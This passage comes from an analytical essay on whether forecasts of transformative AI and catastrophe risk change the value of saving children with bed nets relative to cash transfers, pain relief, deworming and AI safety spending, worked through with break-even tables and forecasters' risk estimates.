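| Equal years, but medicine adds only 20 years | 20 | 50 | 29% |

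If the risk is above the break-even point, the ordinary estimate of the value of saving the child is too high, by at most a factor of six if years count equally. Saving the child still does good, but whether the donor should do something else depends on how much value the alternatives would lose in the same catastrophe.

### Why the reversal point moves so far

A catastrophe takes away the years from 10 to 60 after the rescue, when the child would have been a young adult, a parent, and then close to retirement. A good outcome adds the years after that. So the break-even risk depends on how much the later years matter compared with the earlier ones.

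If all years count equally, the later years far outweigh the 50 that a catastrophe would take, because there are 1,350 of them. With a 3% discount rate, those 50 years are worth 19.2 discounted years, and all the centuries after them are worth only 5.5. A logarithmic valuation gives a result in between because it depends on proportional changes in lifespan. A catastrophe divides the child's total lifespan by about 4, from 65 years to 15, and a good outcome multiplies it by about 22.

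Three other assumptions also move the break-even point. Each column below changes one of them and leaves the rest of the base case alone.

| Valuation | Base case | 10% access | Life twice as good after arrival | Arrival in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 96% | 73% | 98% | 99% |
| Diminishing returns | 93% | 56% | 96% | 97% |
| Logarithm | 68% | 17% | 72% | 89% |
| 3% annual discount | 22% | 3% | 61% | 55% |
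| Nothing past 70 counts | 9% | 1% | 55% | 20% |

Low access to the medicine lowers the tolerable risk of catastrophe the most. Someone who uses the logarithm can tolerate a 68% risk if every survivor gets the medicine, but only 17% if one in ten does. If no one gets it and quality of life doesn't improve, any risk of catastrophe makes the rescue worth less than the life tables imply, because no gain offsets the risk.

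Better lives help the last two valuations most, because the higher quality also applies to the years between 10 and 60. A later arrival of transformative AI helps because the child will already have lived most of an ordinary life by then, and so would lose less in a catastrophe.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts range from under 1% to nearly 100%, and most estimate something slightly different from c, the chance that nearly everyone dies if transformative AI arrives.

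| Forecaster | Date | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2023 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts in the same tournament | 2023 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, median | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, mean | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 16.2% |
| Metaculus users, mean | 2025 | AI's share of the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 8% |
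| AI experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | AI catastrophe this century | 25% |

The top two rows come from a tournament, cited by Hazem, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts debated before giving final answers. The tournament's age is a weakness because superforecasters have underestimated AI progress since then. Samotsvety's figure is even older, but a member of the group wrote under Hazem's post in May 2026 that its current forecasts would probably be similar.

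The 2026 rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June. They are probably the most useful for a donor, because the survey asked about slow and rapid AI progress separately, and the rapid scenario is close to transformative AI. In that scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The 10% is an upper bound on these experts' median estimate of c in the rapid scenario, because any catastrophe that kills nearly everyone also kills more than a tenth of people, but many disasters could kill more than a tenth without coming close to killing everyone.

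The researchers' answers are the hardest to interpret. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers gave answers anywhere from 0% to 70%, so the mean is more than three times the median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey warns that responses depend on apparently unimportant choices of wording. The outcome the researchers were asked about also includes disempowerment, which people could survive. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about their biggest worry and found little sign that it was extinction. But someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

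Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. A donor shouldn't treat these answers as an independent estimate. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models mostly average what people have already written.

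Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, are biased toward predicting survival because their scores won't matter if everyone is dead.

To get c from an overall forecast, a donor has to divide the forecast by the chance that transformative AI arrives at all. If that chance is 80%, roughly what the median expert gave for AGI by 2100, Samotsvety's 25% becomes 31% and the researchers' mean becomes 20%. In the first break-even table, the argument reverses at 29% if medicine adds only 20 years, and Samotsvety's adjusted figure is above that. With a 3% discount, the argument reverses at 22%, just above the researchers' adjusted mean. Excluding the futures in which people lose power but stay alive would lower that mean.

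Some individual estimates are much higher. Samin, who now runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, thinks AI is 70–85% likely to kill everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at over 95% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at under 0.01%. Even one person's estimate can vary. The same paper lists Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, at 10–20%, but MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) quotes him giving 10% over the next 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another.

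MIRI gives no percentage. It believes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", but that governments could prevent this with a sufficiently aggressive response. If they stopped the technology for good, the child would live an ordinary life, the 60 years in the calculation. Donors who share MIRI's view could therefore reach quite different estimates for a rescue today, depending on whether they expect governments to act.

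For a donor who expects full access and centuries of healthy life, most of this disagreement doesn't change the conclusion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older exercise that brought together experts who put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and sceptics who put it at 0.12%. The first figure is more than 160 times the second, but only one of the five valuations, the one that ignores life past 70, gives the two groups different answers. Under the equal-years and diminishing-returns valuations, the argument reverses only if the risk is at least 93%, which would take an estimate like Yudkowsky's. Samin's estimate is high enough to reverse it under the logarithmic valuation.

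That changes if access is likely to be poor. If access is 10%, the argument reverses for a donor who discounts at 3% once the risk of catastrophe reaches only 3%, and many serious forecasts are higher. Such a donor would learn more from working out who will get the medicine than from another survey about extinction.

### When the mean and the median disagree

A high catastrophe risk can shorten the life that a saved child will most likely have while also raising the average. Suppose c is 60% and access is 10%. The child then has these prospects:

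| Outcome | Probability | Years gained | Probability × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies in a catastrophe | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Survives without the new medicine | 36% | 60 | 22 |
| Survives with it | 4% | 1,410 | 56 |
| Average | | | 84 |

The median number of years gained falls from 60 to 10, but the mean rises from 60 to 84. In 96% of cases the child lives no longer than the life table predicts, and in most of those the child dies at fifteen. The remaining 4% of cases account for two-thirds of the mean. If the children in those cases lived ordinary lifespans, the mean would be 30 years, half the original estimate. So whether a forecast of transformative AI raises or lowers the value of the rescue depends on that 4%.

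### Acting on small chances of enormous lives

The best argument for going by the mean anyway is that the alternatives lead to strange choices. Suppose a donor can give a child 1,400 years for certain, or a 99% chance of 14,000 years. The gamble looks better, and so does swapping it for a 98% chance of 140,000 years, and so on, with each swap giving up a hundredth of the remaining chance for a life ten times as long. After a thousand swaps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. A donor who finds that absurd has to refuse one of the swaps, and then explain why such a small cut in the odds matters more than any increase in length.

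However, a donor who goes by the mean can be exploited by anyone who makes a large enough promise. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger offers to give some child a trillion happy years in exchange for your wallet. If you think there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the offer is genuine, the expected gain is 1,000 years, which is more than any bed net could provide. But nobody has evidence that separates one in a billion from one in a trillion, so the decision would rest on a made-up number.

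Valuations that cap the value of a life avoid both problems, because at some point a longer life adds almost nothing and the donor can refuse the next swap. The cap also makes people much less willing to gamble on AI. Growiec and Prettner model a planner who decides for all of humanity whether to develop transformative AI. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would often prefer not to develop it unless the risk of extinction can be eliminated. Abundance can outweigh extinction only if there is no limit to how good life can get. A donor, however, decides only whether the child is alive to face the risk, not whether humanity takes it.

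A simpler fix is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, say 1%, but a donor who applied this rule to each bed net would never buy one, because a single net has only about a 1 in 900 chance of averting a death. Together, 900 nets will save about one child, whereas the chance of a very long life doesn't add up in that way, because all the children share the same future. This difference is a reason to be cautious about risks that everyone shares, but it doesn't help the donor choose a cut-off. The rule also depends on how finely the donor divides up the future. With a 1% cut-off, the donor would count a 1.5% chance that medicine stops ageing, but would ignore the same chance if it were split equally between two kinds of treatment, because each would have only a 0.75% chance.

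These puzzles matter less for the base case, because 1,400 years isn't long enough for a very small chance of it to dominate the estimate. A 1 in 1,000 chance adds 1.4 years. The chance has to be above 4% to add as much as an ordinary 60-year life, and people often act on 4% chances when they buy insurance or agree to surgery. The puzzles matter more when a donor also counts the possibility of much longer lives. A 1 in 1,000 chance of living a million years adds 1,000 years on average, more than most of the estimates so far.

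The 1,400-year figure comes from real death rates, although the medicine it assumes is speculative. No similar evidence supports a lifespan of a million years. It seems reasonable to act on a few per cent chance of living for centuries, with that kind of evidence behind it, and to leave out the million-year life. It also makes sense to check what the donation is worth if the chance of living for centuries is zero.

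### Survival into a life worse than death

A catastrophe that kills the child can make the rescue less valuable but not harmful, since the child still has the years before transformative AI arrives. Surviving could be worse than dying. Growiec and Prettner note that existential risk includes futures in which people live on but are permanently locked into a drastically inferior state. Most such lives might still be worth living, but some might not, for example if an AI or a dictator kept people suffering and wouldn't let them die.

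Let w be the probability of such an outcome, given arrival, and let b be how bad each year of it is, measured against how good an ordinary year is. If these lives also last 1,400 years and everyone else who survives gets the new medicine, the expected value of the rescue is:

V = 10 + (1 − c − w) × 1,400 − w × b × 1,400

Suppose c is 10%. If each bad year is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the rescue does more harm than good only when w is above 45%. If bad years are ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 8%, and if they are a hundred times as bad, it falls to 0.9%. A 3% discount raises the 8% threshold only to about 11%, because it reduces the weight of the good centuries as well as the bad ones.

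So a donor who uses the mean can't include a small chance of a wonderful thousand years and leave out a small chance of a terrible one. But w is much harder to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two more of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. However, billions of people have lived under authoritarian governments, and nearly all of them wanted to go on living. The terrible outcome in the formula would require someone with both the power to keep people alive in misery for centuries and a reason to do so.

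There is some reason to think w is much smaller than c. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them for the resources they use, but it would gain little from keeping them alive to suffer. The remaining causes of such suffering would be cruelty, blackmail between powerful AIs, or a badly specified goal that requires living humans. These are possible, and even a small chance of them may trouble a donor who thinks extreme suffering can be hundreds of times as bad as ordinary life is good.

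If w is high enough to make saving a five-year-old from malaria wrong, it is also high enough that most young people would be better off not wearing a seat belt or seeing a doctor. Hardly anyone who worries about these futures behaves as if that were true. They could be wrong about their own interests, but a donor would need much better evidence than anyone has now to justify letting a child die for this reason.

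## Comparing saving lives with raising incomes and relieving suffering

A catastrophe after ten years would cut the value of saving the child to about a sixth. A donor should still buy nets in that case unless some other programme keeps more of its value, so we also need to estimate how much the catastrophe would reduce the value of the alternatives.

### Nardo's comparison of nets and cash

*Cleo Nardo's quick takes* compares two ways to spend $5,000. One saves a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria. The other sends $1,000, about a year's salary, to each of five two-adult families in Kenya. Nardo values both by how much they raise the logarithm of each person's lifetime welfare, the measure described earlier. The cash doubles each adult's welfare, from 1 unit a year to 2, until ASI arrives.

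Without ASI, the cash raises each adult's lifetime total from 80 to 160, a gain of ln(160 ÷ 80), or 0.69, per adult and 6.93 for ten adults. Saving the child is worth 2.77. If ASI arrives in 50 years, each adult can expect 950,050 units without the cash, nearly all of them from the centuries after ASI arrives. The cash raises this to 950,100, a gain of 0.00005 per adult on the logarithmic scale, while saving the child is worth 12.15.

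| Probability of ASI (p) | Saving the child | Cash for ten adults | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 6.93 | Cash, by 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.46 | 3.47 | The child, by about 2 to 1 |
| 1 | 12.15 | 0.0005 | The child, by about 23,000 to 1 |

The two options are equal where

2.77 + 9.38p = 6.93 − 6.93p

which gives a p of about 25.5%. This p has to cover more than the arrival of ASI, because the model also assumes that it goes well and that its benefits reach both Zambia and Kenya. The long forecast used earlier gives a 57% chance of arrival within 40 years. With a 20% catastrophe risk and 50% access, that leaves only 23%, so a donor with long timelines could accept the whole model and still choose cash (treating every other future as business as usual).

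Nardo also puts Helen Keller International on the welfare side of the comparison, along with GiveDirectly. This looks like a mistake. GiveWell recommends the charity's vitamin A programme mainly because it prevents children's deaths, at about $3,500 each, so the argument should favour it at least as much as it favours nets.

### How long the cash lasts

The post's premise is that the donor is indifferent between the two donations before considering ASI, but its model starts with cash ahead by 2.5 to 1. If we scale the cash down to 40% of its value to make the donor indifferent, any chance of ASI makes saving the child the better choice. The 25.5% threshold therefore comes entirely from a starting gap that contradicts the post's premise.

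The gap arises because the model treats a one-year gift as a lifelong raise. It even counts the adults' welfare as doubled in childhood, before they receive any money. The next table changes only the model's assumption about what the cash does for each of the ten adults.

| Effect of the cash | Value without ASI | Saving the child is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles welfare for all 80 years | 6.93 | 25.5% |
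| Doubles welfare from age 30 to 80 | 4.86 | 15% |
| Raises welfare by 12% from age 30 to 80 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Doubles welfare for one year | 0.12 | 0 |

If income doubles for one year, saving the child does 22 times as much good, even if ASI never comes. Without ASI, the doubling would have to last about 26 years for the two options to be equal.

The evidence suggests that the gain from a cash transfer lasts much closer to one year than to a lifetime. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates that recipients in Kenya consume 57% of the money in the first year, which raises their consumption by 43%. The gain falls from $278 per person in the first year to $84 in the second and $14 in the tenth. The total discounted gain is worth about as much as doubling one person's consumption for 1.14 years.

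GiveWell's figures also include benefits that Nardo's version leaves out. A Kenyan household has about four members, so $5,000 reaches roughly 20 people, and neighbours gain when recipients spend the money locally. Without ASI, saving the child is still better by about ten to one when all 20 recipients are counted, and by about six to one when neighbours are included too.

The gains may last longer than GiveWell assumes. GiveWell paid for a follow-up of a programme in Siaya, Kenya, and GiveDirectly reports early findings that recipients and their neighbours were still spending more up to seven years later. In the preliminary results GiveWell received, recipients were spending 12% more than households in distant villages without the programme, and the gain had barely faded. GiveWell gives these results little weight until they receive outside scrutiny. The 12% row in the table already assumes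 that this gain continues for 50 years, and saving the child still comes out ahead.

So anyone who accepts Nardo's measure of welfare and a realistic account of what cash does should choose nets even without considering AI. The argument about ASI would then change how strongly they prefer nets, but not their choice.

Cash may not lose nearly all its value if ASI is coming. In the model, its value falls by a factor of about 13,000, even though the families eat the same extra meals, because the logarithm measures those meals relative to everything else the family will ever enjoy. Applied to suffering, the same method implies that a year of hunger hardly matters if a very long and happy life follows. That seems wrong to the person who is hungry, and a donor can avoid it by valuing each year's welfare separately.

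Even within the model, the 23,000 to 1 figure is far too high, because cash also prevents some deaths. In a randomised trial in Kenya, GiveDirectly's transfers cut deaths among under-fives by 45%. GiveWell halves this effect to be cautious, and its estimates for Rwanda imply that cash averts roughly one child's death per $140,000. At that rate, $5,000 in cash would avert about 0.036 deaths, which reduces the advantage of nets to about 28 to 1 when ASI is certain.

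### Extinction after ten years

The model leaves out the possibility of catastrophe. When a commenter raised this, Nardo replied that the argument would still be persuasive with an 80% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of extreme longevity and welfare, and a 10% chance of business as usual. Nardo didn't calculate this. To check it, we can assume that extinction or ASI comes in ten years and that the adults who receive cash are 30 now.

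| Outcome | Probability | Saving the child | Cash, lifelong gain | Cash, one-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 80% | 1.10 | 2.23 | 0.25 |
| Longevity and welfare | 10% | 12.19 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Business as usual | 10% | 2.77 | 6.93 | 0.12 |
| Average | | 2.38 | 2.48 | 0.21 |

Under Nardo's original assumption about cash, the two donations do about the same amount of good, with cash 4% ahead. That lead disappears if the adults' welfare doubles only from age 30. The reply is therefore partly right. AI greatly narrows the gap between nets and cash, which started out 2.5 times as good, but it doesn't clearly make nets the better choice.

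With the one-year gain, saving the child beats cash by 11 to 1, down from 22 to 1 without ASI, so the result doesn't clearly vindicate Nardo. The lead shrinks because a good year is a larger share of a life that ends at 40 than of one that ends at 80, and so counts for more on a logarithmic scale. On the more realistic assumption about cash, an 80% extinction risk therefore makes nets look worse relative to cash, though nets remain much better.

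Nardo went further and guessed that nets would beat cash even with one year left, a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of extreme longevity, because Nardo would rather avoid a 10% chance of dying from malaria this year than double their consumption for the year. The figure is 10% because nets help one person for every ten helped by cash. In the model, saving the child is worth 0.30 and the cash 0.31, which is effectively a tie. Many people would share Nardo's preference, but that may be because a 10% risk of death is frightening, and the model doesn't include fear.

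### The risk at which cash overtakes nets

GiveWell's weights are a more realistic starting point than Nardo's model, and on them nets are two to three times as cost-effective as cash. GiveWell expects the gains from cash to end within ten years, so recipients would get almost all of them whether transformative AI then went well or badly. Only the value of saving the child has to change, which makes the comparison fairly simple.

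The table shows the catastrophe risk above which a donor should switch from nets to cash, for each of the five valuations of a long life used earlier. The first column is for a donor who thinks nets and cash are equally good before considering AI. The other two are for a donor who starts out thinking nets are 2.5 times as good as cash. All three columns assume that transformative AI arrives in ten years and that cash is worth the same in every outcome.

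| Valuation | Equal at the start, full access | Nets 2.5 times as good, full access | Nets 2.5 times as good, no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 96% | 99% | 72% |
| Diminishing returns | 93% | 99% | 82% |
| Logarithm of total lifespan | 68% | never | never |
| 3% annual discount | 22% | 90% | 87% |
| Nothing past 70 counts | 9% | 75% | 72% |

The first column repeats the break-even risks from the base case, because a donor who starts out indifferent should switch as soon as AI makes saving a life worth less than usual. The break-even risks in the other two columns depend much less on the ethics of long lives. Someone who accepts GiveWell's comparison can ignore life extension and still prefer nets unless the catastrophe risk is above 72%. Samin's and Yudkowsky's estimates could exceed that, but the estimates from the surveys and forecasting groups are all well below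 it.

The answer depends on how the donor compares a death with a gain in income. GiveWell calls this one of its main uncertainties about cash. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) says that the grantmaker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives health effects 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does. That would make nets about 3.1 times as good as cash at the start, and raise the lowest figure in the middle column from 75% to 83%. For a donor who gives income two and a half times GiveWell's weight, the first column applies, and there the value of a long life matters a great deal.

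### Cook's fast and slow programmes

Cash does well in a catastrophe because it works quickly. Tristan Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* builds a whole model on that difference. A "fast" programme produces all its benefit in the first year. A "slow" one adds to a stock of benefits that lasts for years but gradually wears away. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

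- Money: dM/dt = rM − F − S
- Stock of slow benefits: dB/dt = kS^α − λB
- Total value: U = ∫ [(jF)^β + B] × P(no AGI by t) × e^(−δt) dt

M is the money left, r is the return on it, and F and S are the yearly spending on fast and slow programmes. The constants j and k set how effective the spending is, while α and β set how quickly its returns diminish. The stock B decays at rate λ, and δ is a discount for other risks. The model finds the spending in each year that maximises U. It also includes a chance that the donor gets a year's warning of AGI, in which case all the remaining money goes to fast programmes.

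Cook's example, described earlier, also assumes that money earns 5% a year, that the discount for other risks is 3%, and that there is a 50% chance of a warning. A simpler calculation with the same ratios between fast and slow programmes shows how soon AGI would have to arrive for the fast ones to produce more benefit. The slow programme produces 1 unit of benefit in its first year and 20 in total, so its benefits decline by about 5% a year. The fast programme produces 5 units once. If there is also a constant yearly chance h that AGI ends the slow programme's benefits, their total becomes 1 ÷ (0.05 + h). This falls to 5, equal to the fast programme's total, when h reaches 15%, or about a 50% chance of AGI within four and a half years.

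The short forecast used earlier, with a 60% chance of arrival in five years, is beyond that point. At the 3.8% a year implied by Cotra's 2022 forecast, the slow programme would still produce 11 units, more than twice as many as the fast one. Cook would shift some money sooner than this, because each programme does less good as its budget grows. But Cook warns that the model isn't very robust, is sensitive to its inputs and is meant as an illustration. It assumes, for example, that opportunities to do good stay the same over time.

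Saving a child's life fits neither the fast nor the slow class. It isn't fast, because after one year the child has lived only one of the 60 expected extra years. If we call it slow, the formula multiplies the benefits at each later time t by P(no AGI by t), so the child's life stops counting when AGI arrives, even if the child is alive and well. For saved lives, the formula should instead use the probability of no catastrophe by t, and it should allow the benefits to grow if AGI arrives and goes well.

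People who expect AGI soon often still count bed nets among the programmes that help quickly. In the comments on *Should global health donors focus on R&D?*, someone who put the chance of AGI in about four years at 50% recommended programmes that "pay off quickly", such as bed nets and GiveDirectly. A commenter on *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* similarly argued that nets last only about three years, so AI shouldn't affect a donor's willingness to buy them unless it arrives in about four. Both are right that nets prevent deaths quickly, which makes it unlikely that AI would have saved the same children anyway. However, most of the benefit is the rest of the child's life, which depends on what happens after the net wears out.

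The four kinds of programme compare as follows if transformative AI arrives in ten years:

| Programme | When people benefit | If arrival goes well | If it is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | Within days | Keeps its value | Keeps its value |
| Cash | 85% within five years | Keeps nearly all its value | Keeps nearly all its value |
| Deworming | In adulthood | May lose most of its value | Loses nearly all its value |
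| Averting a child's death | Over the rest of the child's life | Keeps its value or gains a great deal | Loses about five-sixths |

Deworming programmes give children pills that clear parasitic worms. GiveWell values them mainly because treated children may earn more as adults, but in ten years many of those children will have barely started work. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that rapid growth would make such programmes much less attractive to donors, because the extra income would matter less to people who were already richer. It adds that nobody can predict well what an extra year of schooling or a stronger body would be worth in that economy.

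A commenter replied that growth would have to reach low-income people in developing countries, and that the gains from industrialisation had taken a long time to do so. If growth takes 30 years to reach them after transformative AI arrives, a child dewormed today will have earned most of the extra income before then. Such a delay would strengthen the case for deworming but weaken the case for saving lives now in the hope of life extension. A donor who expects AI's benefits to reach poor countries slowly shouldn't assume that every child saved by a bed net will get the new medicine promptly.

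In a column carried by the Taipei Times (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests sorting programmes instead by how hard it is to reverse the harms they address. If AI makes the distant future better, perhaps with medicines that let people live ten years longer, preventing harms that are hard to reverse becomes more valuable. Cowen's examples are childhood lead poisoning, which can permanently lower intelligence, and malnutrition. Problems that we can fix later become less urgent, because AI might cut the cost of fixing them from $10 billion to $5 billion within a decade.

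Death is the clearest case of an irreversible harm, which supports funding bed nets. Poverty also does some irreversible harm. A future society could make a Kenyan family rich in 2036, but it couldn't give them back the ten years they spent hungry. Waiting to help them makes sense only if helping later is enough cheaper to justify those years.

### Relieving pain

The same is true of pain. A patient with untreated cancer pain benefits from morphine this week, whatever happens in 2036. Many such patients will die before transformative AI arrives. They have no long future that would make their relief small by comparison, so even Nardo's logarithm gives no reason to discount it.

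This makes pain relief a good test of how much a donor's preference for nets depends on AI. Suppose a pain programme costs $300 for relief worth as much as a year of healthy life. Without transformative AI, nets cost about $92 per year of the child's ordinary lifespan, so they are over three times as good. If a catastrophe in ten years is certain, nets cost $550 per year of life and the pain programme is nearly twice as good. If every year counts equally and the child gains 1,410 years, nets cost less than $4 per year.

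The donor should switch to pain relief when nets add fewer than about 18 expected years of life. That happens when the risk of catastrophe is above 83% if there is no new medicine, or above 99% if there is full access to it. Someone who gives much more weight to a year of severe pain than to a healthy year would switch sooner. If relieving a year of severe pain were worth four healthy years, for example, the pain relief programme would be slightly better than nets in a world without AI. Whether nets could do better with AI would then depend almost entirely on the chance of a much longer life.

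*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* argues that even if AI solves a problem in five years, a programme that addresses it now still provides five years of worthwhile benefits. A commenter proposed a more moderate rule, in which transformative AI reduces the value of other causes by perhaps 50–90%. One of the post's writers replied that a single percentage can't replace an assessment of each case, since AI might also make some problems worse or make present decisions more important. The comparison of nets and pain relief supports this reply. Cutting the value of both by 50% would leave their ranking unchanged, even though AI could enormously increase the value of nets and would barely affect that of pain relief.

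### Which risks to discount for

A discount rate for transformative AI is a rule of this kind. GiveWell's 4% rate, which OscarD wanted to raise in 2022, has three parts (GiveWell 2020): 1.7% because people will probably be richer later and need extra income less, 0.9% because some uncounted benefits of income build up over time, and 1.4% because some upheaval might prevent the expected gains.

OscarD proposed changing only the last part of the discount rate. Besides Cotra's forecast, the post used a survey of 738 experts whose median date for transformative AI was 2059, which implies a chance of about 1.9% a year. Based on the survey, OscarD suggested a total rate of 5%, which would lower the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by 19%. A 7% rate would lower it by nearly half.

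Transformative AI would also affect the first part. GiveWell's 1.7% assumes that consumption grows by 3% a year. If it grew by 10%, the same formula would give about 5.5%, because people would get richer faster and an extra 10% of income would matter less to them. The higher rate would apply only once the growth had reached them, which is one reason a single constant rate works badly here. MichaelStJules raised a similar objection to increasing the upheaval part, even for income, when warning OscarD about delays in poor countries.

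Donors can discount saved lives for any arrival of transformative AI or, as MichaelStJules proposed, only for catastrophe, and this choice can double the estimated benefit. Suppose transformative AI has a 3.8% chance of arriving each year and a 20% risk of catastrophe when it does, which makes the yearly risk of catastrophe about 0.76%. If a saved child has 60 ordinary years ahead, discounting at 3.8% leaves about 24 of them, while discounting at 0.76% leaves about 48. The higher rate treats a good arrival as if it killed the child. The lower rate is correct if the child will live an ordinary life unless there is a catastrophe, but it leaves out any gains from new medicine.

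GiveWell had never applied its 4% discount rate to saved lives. It uses the rate for future income, including the extra earnings of children who were healthier because of nets or vitamin A, and states that it doesn't discount mortality benefits. *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates* (Joshi 2022) found one exception, a 0.5% rate for future deaths averted by New Incentives. Joshi also tested a 10% rate in a copy of GiveWell's model, which lowered the estimate for AMF by 14% and those for four deworming charities by 64–68%.

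GiveWell still uses a 4% discount rate, which appears in its report on GiveDirectly, last updated in October 2025. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* recommended in January 2026 that GiveWell raise it only to 4.3%. The review itself had spent relatively little time on the risk of upheaval, partly because the reviewers expected it to be hard to make progress on. In a reply to Kokotajlo, GiveWell said that even a 10% rate probably wouldn't change its list of top charities, although it would make deworming look less cost-effective.

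Leaving saved lives undiscounted avoids OscarD's mistake but introduces an inconsistency. Joshi points out that GiveWell allows for a catastrophe when it values a dewormed child's future income but ignores it when it values a rescued child's future life. Joshi suggests estimating the remaining years of life for each age group and applying the upheaval rate to them, but suspects that this might not change the result much.

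That depends on which upheavals count. Applying the full 1.4% to the child's 60 years would cut them by nearly a third, to about 41. But GiveWell's 1.4% includes political instability and major economic changes, which the child would usually survive. In a rough list of risks, Joshi puts AI extinction at only 0.1% a year, based on a 10% chance this century. That rate would cut the 60 years by just 3%. For a donor who thinks the risk is ten times higher, the cut would be about a quarter, which could change a close decision between two charities but is too small to put cash ahead of nets on GiveWell's weights.

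## Comparing saving lives with other ways to reach the same future

Cash transfers and pain relief do most of their good before transformative AI arrives. A donor who cares about the centuries afterwards should also compare bed nets with other ways of helping people alive today survive into that future. Bed nets keep children alive until transformative AI arrives, while research that makes AI safer lowers the chance that everyone dies once it does.

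If transformative AI goes well and its medicine lets survivors expect 1,400 more years instead of 50, a child who lives to see it gains 28 times as many years, and everyone else who does gains far more too. Seat belts, HIV drugs and a treaty that prevents a war therefore also become more valuable. The prospect of a very long life is a reason to spend more on keeping people alive, but not a reason for a donor to choose bed nets over reducing the risk from AI.

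### What $1 billion would have to achieve

If saving a life costs about $5,000, $1 billion spent on nets would save 200,000 people. The real number would be lower, because AMF would run out of the most cost-effective places to send nets. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.0024 percentage points would save as many in expectation. A $5,000 donation would need to cut the risk by about one in eight billion to do as much good as spending it on nets.

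The nets would almost certainly save a great many children, whereas the safety spending would have about a 1 in 41,000 chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. A donor who dislikes long odds could reasonably ask for the safety spending to cut the risk by more than 0.0024 percentage points.

However, nets don't protect children from a catastrophe. If the risk is 50%, only about 100,000 of the 200,000 would survive arrival, so cutting the risk by 0.0012 percentage points would get as many people to the good future. The next table adds three smaller corrections for arrival in ten years. It counts the ten years the children live before arrival. It excludes the roughly 8% of people alive today who will die before then, at the rate of 170,000 deaths a day given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It also accounts for the average living person having only 40 ordinary years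 left, compared with the child's 60.

| Catastrophe risk | Cut needed to match nets, no new medicine | Cut needed, if everyone gets 1,400 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0045 points | 0.0024 points |
| 50% | 0.0028 points | 0.0013 points |
| 90% | 0.0012 points | 0.0003 points |

At a 10% risk, the new medicine raises the value of saving the child 23-fold, from 55 years to 1,270. But it also means that safety work has to reduce the risk by only half as much to be as good as nets. The medicine nearly eliminates the advantage nets have from saving young children, who have more ordinary years ahead than most people.

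Unequal access to the medicine would make the comparison favour safety even more. If the catastrophe risk is 10%, and the medicine reaches half the world's people but only a tenth of the children nets save, the required cut in risk falls to about 0.0007 percentage points. All these figures leave out people who aren't born yet. A donor who takes the impersonal view would count them, so the required cut would be smaller still.

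### What a cut in risk might cost

Nobody knows how much risk $1 billion could remove. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, comes at the question from the other side and asks what share of its income a country should be willing to spend. In the model, people give up some consumption for ten years and then face a single risk of extinction. The best share, s, satisfies:

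s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption, because US agencies value a life at around $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 2% of its income.

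The full model's baseline estimate is higher, at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, without counting future generations. It assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

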